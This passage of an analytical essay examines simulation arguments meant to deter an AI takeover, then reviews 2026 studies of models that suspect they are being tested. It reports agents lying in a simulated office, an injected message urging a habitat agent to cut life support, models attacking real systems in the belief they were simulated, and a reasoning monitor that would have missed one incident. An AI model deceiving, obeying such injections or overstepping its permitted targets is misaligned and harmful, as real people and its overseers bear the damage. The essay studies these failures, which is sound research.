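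The AI has to commit itself, by modifying itself, while it is still young. As it colonises more space, it will find it harder to believe that anyone would simulate so much, but by then it will already be committed. Testing whether the world is real before committing counts as breaking the rules. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, makes a similar point about humanity. He argues that simulators and other powerful civilisations can influence places they don't control if the people there care about something those civilisations do control and expect them to respond to how people behave. This would give us prudential reasons to respect their norms, in addition to possible moral ones. But he notes that some of these prudential reasons may depend on uncertainty that a better-informed civilisation would not have.

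Matolcsi admits the plan could fail in many ways. An AI in a hurry might kill enormous numbers of people during its takeover because it values winning more than the planets it would forfeit. An AI that wants to survive might conquer the universe first and then run many simulations of its own early existence in which every copy gets what it wants. This resembles Dr. Evil's plan to fill his base with brains, and Matolcsi doesn't know whether an AI would prefer this strategy to cooperating.

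### Soares's case against the plan

Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, argued that humans can't use simulation arguments to make a superintelligence submit. Matolcsi agrees that the weaker plans would fail, such as running simulations with today's technology or asking for half the universe while offering less than that in return. They disagree about whether a successful humanity would have enough resources to save an unsuccessful one.

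Let σ be the chance that a civilisation like ours succeeds, and suppose that each success leads to n simulations. The odds that a young AI is simulated are then σn to 1 − σ, and an AI that wants as many planets as possible complies when

σ × n × r > (1 − σ) × c

n × r is the total number of planets the successful civilisation is prepared to hand over. If σ is 20% and c is one planet, any total above four is enough. But Soares warns that being 20% confident of success is different from succeeding in 20% of the possible futures that branch off from today. Our fate may already be almost settled, even though we don't know which way. If survival would take 75 lucky quantum coincidences, each with a chance of one half, σ is 2^−75. The successful civilisation would then have to hand over about 4 × 10^22 planets, nearly forty times as many as the table assumes are within reach. Matolcsi replies that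 the relevant σ is the success rate of civilisations broadly like ours, including those that diverged from us two hundred years ago, and he sees no reason to think this rate is astronomically small.

Soares also doubts that the successful civilisation could know which AIs to simulate. In the discussion under Matolcsi's post, he argued that if there are 2^N plausible AIs, each gets a 2^−N share of the simulators' attention, so an AI should be very confident that it is real. Matolcsi answered that the AI is just as uncertain about which details to expect in reality. Suppose civilisations succeed half the time and each success runs two simulations of a takeover. An AI that knows only this should think it has a 2/3 chance of being simulated. Learning that gravity is 9.8 m/s² or that its creators have two eyes shouldn't change this, as long as such facts are equally surprising whether the AI is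 real or simulated.

Matolcsi's answer seems right for a young AI that can't tell which histories physics really produces. Soares's objection is much stronger for an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power, which could work that out.

Soares's remaining objection is that an AI that cares about how its copies fare would follow the policy of ignoring simulators. He argued that it would treat the offer as a kind of threat, which humans would have no reason to make to an AI that was going to refuse. Matolcsi says he is threatening nobody, because an AI that wants paperclips does better overall if humans run the simulations and reward it. This reasonably defends the offer of ten planets, as long as the rewards outweigh what the AI gives up. His terms for an AI that wants to survive are closer to a threat, since a simulated AI that refuses has at least a 75% chance of being switched off.

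### Simulation Theology

Matolcsi would leave an AI to work out who might be simulating it. Habdank would instead train it on a complete worldview called Simulation Theology. In this worldview, our universe exists to train a model of human intelligence, much as engineers train robots in simulation. A being called the "Higher-Level Optimizer" runs the universe, sees everything in it, and may end it if humanity stops producing useful data. The optimizer isn't training the AI, so the AI can't take humanity's place, and it would cease to exist if the simulation ended.

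Habdank wants the AI to care about human flourishing for its own sake, with deterrence as a backstop. He describes the deterrence with a version of the compliance formula. Suppose the AI gives the worldview probability p, and thinks a harmful plan has probability q of making the optimizer intervene or end the simulation. If the plan would gain it G, and it values the continuation of the simulation at L, it should abandon the plan when

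p × q × L > G

With p at 1% and q at 10%, L has to be more than 1,000 times G to deter the AI. Habdank argues that L is large for any AI that values its own existence or humanity's, and that the AI can't assume q is small, because it can't see how much harm the optimizer tolerates. The argument is weaker for an AI with bounded utility. If L can't exceed 1, the same probabilities deter only plans with G below 0.001.

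Believing in simulators doesn't by itself make anyone considerate. Habdank cites Robin Hanson, who argued that people who might be simulated should, other things being equal, live more for today, be more entertaining and care less about others. Simulation Theology therefore specifies what the simulation is for, but this also creates a new risk, because an adversary could claim to speak for the optimizer. To address this, Habdank proposes a rule that no message from the optimizer, real or fake, can authorise an action the AI wouldn't otherwise take. If the rival company told the greenhouse program that its creator wanted the door code, a program that followed this rule wouldn't reveal it.

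The AI would also know that people had constructed the worldview. Habdank considers presenting it as fact dishonest, and wants the AI to treat it as an open hypothesis. Deterrence doesn't require certainty, but it weakens as p falls. An AI might also profess the belief without holding it.

Habdank, Bostrom, Casper, Matolcsi and Soares all rely on argument and report no experiments. Habdank does propose a test that compares the full worldview with eight alternatives, including an untrained baseline, an all-seeing observer without consequences, a threat of shutdown without an observer, an equally elaborate but irrelevant cosmology, and the same commitments stated as plain rules. If the rules worked as well as the worldview, he says, developers should use the rules. The easiest version of the test would put each text in the instructions a language model reads before a conversation, though Habdank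 points out that the model might ignore the text or play along with it.

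## A case with known answers: language models that suspect a test

Habdank's proposed test would show whether language models behave differently after reading about simulators. Some models already raise a related possibility unprompted, writing "this is a test" in their reasoning partway through a task. Whoever set the task knows whether they are right. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's tendency to recognise, or say, that someone is testing it.

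### What "this is a test" can mean

This hypothesis is much more definite than the demon's threat. The simulator would be a developer or an outside institute, and its purpose would be to find out what the model will do. The hypothesis also predicts signs a model can look for, such as placeholder names or a clock that behaves oddly. A language model can use the word "test" to refer to real tests because, like the greenhouse program trained on outside records, it learned the word from people who had seen them. Even the prior can mostly be found by counting. The company that ran its coding assistant 1,000 times in tests and 10,000 times in real work could tell it that one run in 11 was a test.

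But the phrase combines several claims that can be true or false separately. The model may be in training, where its answers change the network, or in an evaluation, where they usually only inform a decision. Its tools and the people it deals with may each be simulated or real. Even during a test, the model may be allowed to act on real systems. The table compares ordinary use with four kinds of test from 2026.

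| Situation | Is somebody testing the model? | Systems it acts on | People it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | No | Real | Real |
| Simulated office | Yes | Simulated | Invented employees |
| Simulated lunar habitat | Yes | Simulated | An invented crew |
| Hacking exercise with internet access by mistake | Yes | Some simulated, some real | Real outsiders |
| Hacking exercise with internet access on purpose | Yes | Some simulated, some real | Real outsiders |

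"This is a test" is true in the last four rows, but someone can still get hurt in two of them. A model that concludes nobody can get hurt because it is in a test will sometimes be badly wrong.

### Suspicion in a simulated office

The office scenario comes from *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026). Four employees are each represented by an AI agent, and the agents have to agree on who does which task. Two of the employees, Alice and Carol, have told friends in private messages that they won't work with Bob because he harassed them, but one of the two has to work with him. The agent that chairs the discussion keeps asking for reasons. An agent that tries to keep its employee away from Bob therefore can't be honest, keep the secret and get the work staffed all at once. Of the 135 agents that tried to avoid Bob, 107 gave false or misleading reasons, though nobody had told them to.

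To find out how many agents suspected a test, Taraz and colleagues had a language model examine the agents' reasoning in three passes. They used 70 runs of five agents each, 350 agents in all, with seven open-weight models (whose trained networks anyone can download). The first pass flagged 140 agents whose reasoning seemed to step outside the story. The second listed 3,768 sentences from those agents, and the third reread each sentence in context and kept only 38% of them. The rejected sentences correctly described the invented company from the inside. For example, everyone in that company has an AI assistant, so an agent that writes "Dan's agent = me" is stating an ordinary fact about the office.

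The sentences that remained gave three groups:

- 90 agents (26%) suspected an evaluation. They treated the situation, the people or the data as something somebody had constructed.
- 38 agents (11%) noticed only that the environment was simulated, mostly because the clock moved forward each time they used a tool.
- 222 agents (63%) wrote neither.

Counting everyone the first pass flagged would have given 40% instead of 26%.

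All seven models worked in the same office, and the right answer for each was that it was being tested. DeepSeek V4 Flash suspected an evaluation in 37 of its 50 places, but Kimi K3 did so in only one. GLM 5.3 suspected an evaluation in two places and in 18 others noticed only that the clock was simulated. The evidence was much the same for each model, so most of the difference must come from what the models expect, notice or write down.

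Of the 90 agents that suspected a test, 73 also reasoned about what the scenario was for. One wrote, "The test probably wants me to: NOT reveal the Bob reason publicly." In the compliance formula's terms, that agent had guessed at r, what the simulator rewards, as well as s.

Suspicion had little visible effect on honesty. Among the agents for Alice and Carol, 34 of the 41 that suspected an evaluation made false or misleading claims (83%), compared with 66 of the 89 that showed no awareness (74%). Two DeepSeek models accounted for 31 of the 41 suspicious agents, and they deceived at similar rates whether or not they suspected anything. Taraz and colleagues conclude that the data rule out a large effect, but it is safer to conclude only that suspicion doesn't make agents much more honest. The odds of deceiving were 1.7 times as high among the suspicious agents, with a rough 95% interval of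 0.7 to 4.3, so a sizeable increase in deception remains possible.

### Removing the clues

A tester can try to keep the model from suspecting a test by making the simulation more convincing. Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, did this with a lunar habitat based on a NASA life-support simulator. An agent has to keep four astronauts alive, working in shifts of four simulated hours. From the seventh shift on, an attacker adds messages to the readings the agent has to look at, trying to persuade it that keeping the crew alive isn't its job and to get it to switch off life support. Habdank ran 893 episodes with 11 models and kept 720 after technical checks.

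In early runs, agents worked out that the habitat was a simulation. The equipment showed zeros at the start because it had never run. Timestamps counted up from zero, the crew had placeholder names, and two readings in the same shift could have exactly the same time. One agent recognised the simulator from the names of its sensors. Habdank then ran the habitat for a day before the agent arrived, added a moving clock, and used realistic dates, realistic equipment names and the names of living astronauts.

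Agents then stopped calling the habitat a simulation in their shift reports. In 672 analysed episodes, words such as "simulation" appeared in only three reports, always after the attack had begun, and none of the three agents claimed to be in a simulation. But some models also return a trace of their private reasoning, and in some of these traces such words appeared before the attack. The table counts the episodes in which this happened.

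| Model | Episodes with a reasoning trace | Trace mentions a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 140 | 11 (8%) |
| Grok 4.7 | 72 | 54 (75%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33 | 1 (3%) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69 | 14 (20%) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74 | 25 (34%) |

The corrections therefore changed what agents reported, but they don't show that the agents believed the habitat was real. In 52 of Grok 4.7's 54 episodes, the first mention came in the first shift, while the agent was looking over the plant. GPT-5.6 and the Claude models returned no traces, so nobody can tell whether they suspected anything. The word count is also a crude measure, because an agent may talk about simulating a plant without doubting that the plant is real, or recognise a simulation without ever writing the word.

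The attack that Habdank used on the Grok models was itself a simulation hypothesis. It claimed that the habitat was a rehearsal, that the crew were part of the exercise and that passing required switching life support off. Grok 4.7 obeyed this text in all six episodes when the system prompt described the message channel as the agent's own commission, and in none of six when the prompt described it as messages from a peer. In each condition, five of the six agents had mentioned a simulation before the attack, so their behavior depended much more on who seemed to be speaking than on whether they had called the setting simulated.

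The argument for leaving life support on is the same as for the greenhouse's frost alarm, and it applies even if the agent is nearly sure it is simulated. The attack weakens that argument by adding a reward for switching life support off. One agent that refused wrote that its duty did not depend on whether the habitat was simulated. This is close to the rule in Habdank's Simulation Theology that no message from a simulator can authorise harm. Claude Sonnet 5 did not switch life support off in any episode.

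It is hard to infer an agent's values from these results. The crew didn't exist, and an agent that cut the power because it was sure of this would have harmed nobody. But its record would look exactly like that of an agent that would cut the power to a real crew on the moon.

### How the suspicion changes between models

The jump from Grok 4.6 to Grok 4.7 suggests that a figure measured on one version of a model may not hold for the next. Part of the change may come from the set-up, because Habdank ran the newer model at its highest reasoning setting and allowed it more tool calls per shift. The newer model's longer traces don't explain the difference, since it mentioned simulation about ten times as often per character.

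Habdank cites earlier work showing that models can often tell when they are being evaluated, and a study of open-weight reasoning models in which saying so had only a limited effect on their behaviour. The office and the habitat fit that pattern, but neither resembles the case that worries developers most. The agents in the office had no explicit payoffs, whereas the strategic coding assistant in the imperfect-recall models gains by behaving well whenever it might be in a test. The weak link between suspicion and behaviour in the office is therefore poor evidence about an agent with that incentive.

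### The opposite error

In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The task was to find hidden information, the "flag", by breaking into an invented target. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the instructions told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. When Claude came across real systems, it treated them as part of the exercise.

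Descartes worried about taking an invented world for a real one. Here, models seemed to take part of the real world for an invented one. Three of them were involved, and they reacted differently to signs of reality:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and carried on. It assumed that the real company was a permitted target.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be a real attack, and not acceptable, if the internet was real. It then argued itself back to the view that everything was simulated. One of its reasons was that the systems gave the date as 2026.
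- An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided that it was on a complete replica. Much later it realised its mistake and stopped.

A model's training text ends some time before anyone uses the model, so the true date can look like a made-up date in the future. If that is what misled Mythos 5, its training led it to mistake an ordinary fact about the real world for a sign of a test.

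Anthropic at first attributed the incidents to false beliefs. It said that the models, having been told there was no internet, had "arguably reasonably" concluded that what they found was simulated. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew part of that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It also reported a fourth incident, with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and found no others as serious in a scan of about 481 million transcripts.

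The new explanation is that Claude's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue. The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model individual results from the incident, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to see signs of a real system. The investigators also edited the evidence and reran the model from points within the incident. When the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but acted almost the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. During the incident, it had written in several places that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real. Measurements of its internal activity gave weak evidence that it was less sure than it claimed.

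Mythos 5 may have only half believed that it was in a simulation, or it may not have cared enough for the belief to matter, so it is too simple to say that it wrongly believed this. Opus 4.7 was instead mistaken about whether it had permission. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

Even a sincere belief that the target was simulated would have been a poor excuse for breaking in, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the flag is worth 1 unit and a break-in does 1,000 units of damage if the target is real. Breaking in is then worthwhile only if the odds of a simulation are above 1,000 to 1. Before the model had seen any evidence, odds of 10,000 to 1 might have been defensible, because its instructions described a simulation and such exercises are normally sealed off. But if the signs it found are 100 times as likely on the real internet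 as in a sealed exercise, the odds fall to 100 to 1, which is too low to justify breaking in. Under the research model's replica theory, the odds would not fall, because a perfect replica would contain the same signs as the real internet. But that theory should have started with very low odds, since copying the whole internet would be an extremely expensive way to test a model.

The assumption that every target belongs to the exercise may also be right in nearly every run, so developers who grade it by its average accuracy will see almost nothing wrong. Like the bounds on total error, the average doesn't show whether the few mistakes happen in the cases where they do the most damage.

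Anthropic tried to reproduce the Mythos 5 incident in an artificial environment. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after saying, this time correctly, that the environment was simulated. A simulation can't directly test what a model does when it wrongly thinks it is in one. Anthropic's tests also showed that its monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the original incident, because they too accepted Mythos 5's argument that nothing was real.

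### When the internet is real on purpose

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. It had deliberately given its agents internet access. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that the institute ran a cybersecurity test 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real targets outside the test, 17 with Mythos 5 and two with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some involved deceiving real people. The most serious attempts failed.

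The false belief explains less here. Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet, colluded and tried to plant* reports that Mythos 5 first wrote in its reasoning that the whole internet might be simulated. It later judged that the site it was using was probably real, noted that the consequences would be real too, and continued. Taraz and colleagues, summarising AISI's report, mention agents that repeatedly reasoned they might be in a simulation and explained away evidence against it. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that AISI is not certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed in a fictional scenario.

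OpenAI's models had also reached real systems in July, after breaking out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic contrasts this with its own incidents, in which Claude used a connection that was already open. A model that breaks out has presumably distinguished the inside of its environment from the outside, but it could still think the outside is part of the exercise. The breakout alone therefore doesn't show which error, if any, the model made.

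### What the model has learned, and what it has not

Anthropic looked for the source of the biased reasoning in Claude's training and found no single cause. Examples appeared during training but didn't become more common over time. Adding training environments aimed at good behaviour reduced the bias on a separate test. This suggests that concluding "it's only a simulation" is partly a learned habit, and that developers can weaken it without first determining what the model believes. The findings also make the third training history less hypothetical, because a program can learn to apply "simulated" to whatever resembles its past exercises. Christiano's markers of what is real could fail in the same way.

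None of this changes the probability that a distant superintelligence is running copies of anyone. The habitat contained clues because Habdank had limited time and computing power, and he removed many of them once agents had pointed them out. Simulators with a universe's worth of computing power needn't leave clues such as a stopped clock. Developers' records of which runs were tests also contain no information about what civilisations elsewhere choose to simulate.

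The models' own suspicions are no better as evidence that our whole world, laboratories included, is a simulation. Grok 4.7 mentioned a simulation in 54 of 72 episodes. If the world were simulated, the engineers in it would train the model on the same text in the same way, and it would mention a simulation in the same episodes. Its suspicions therefore don't change the odds that the world is simulated.
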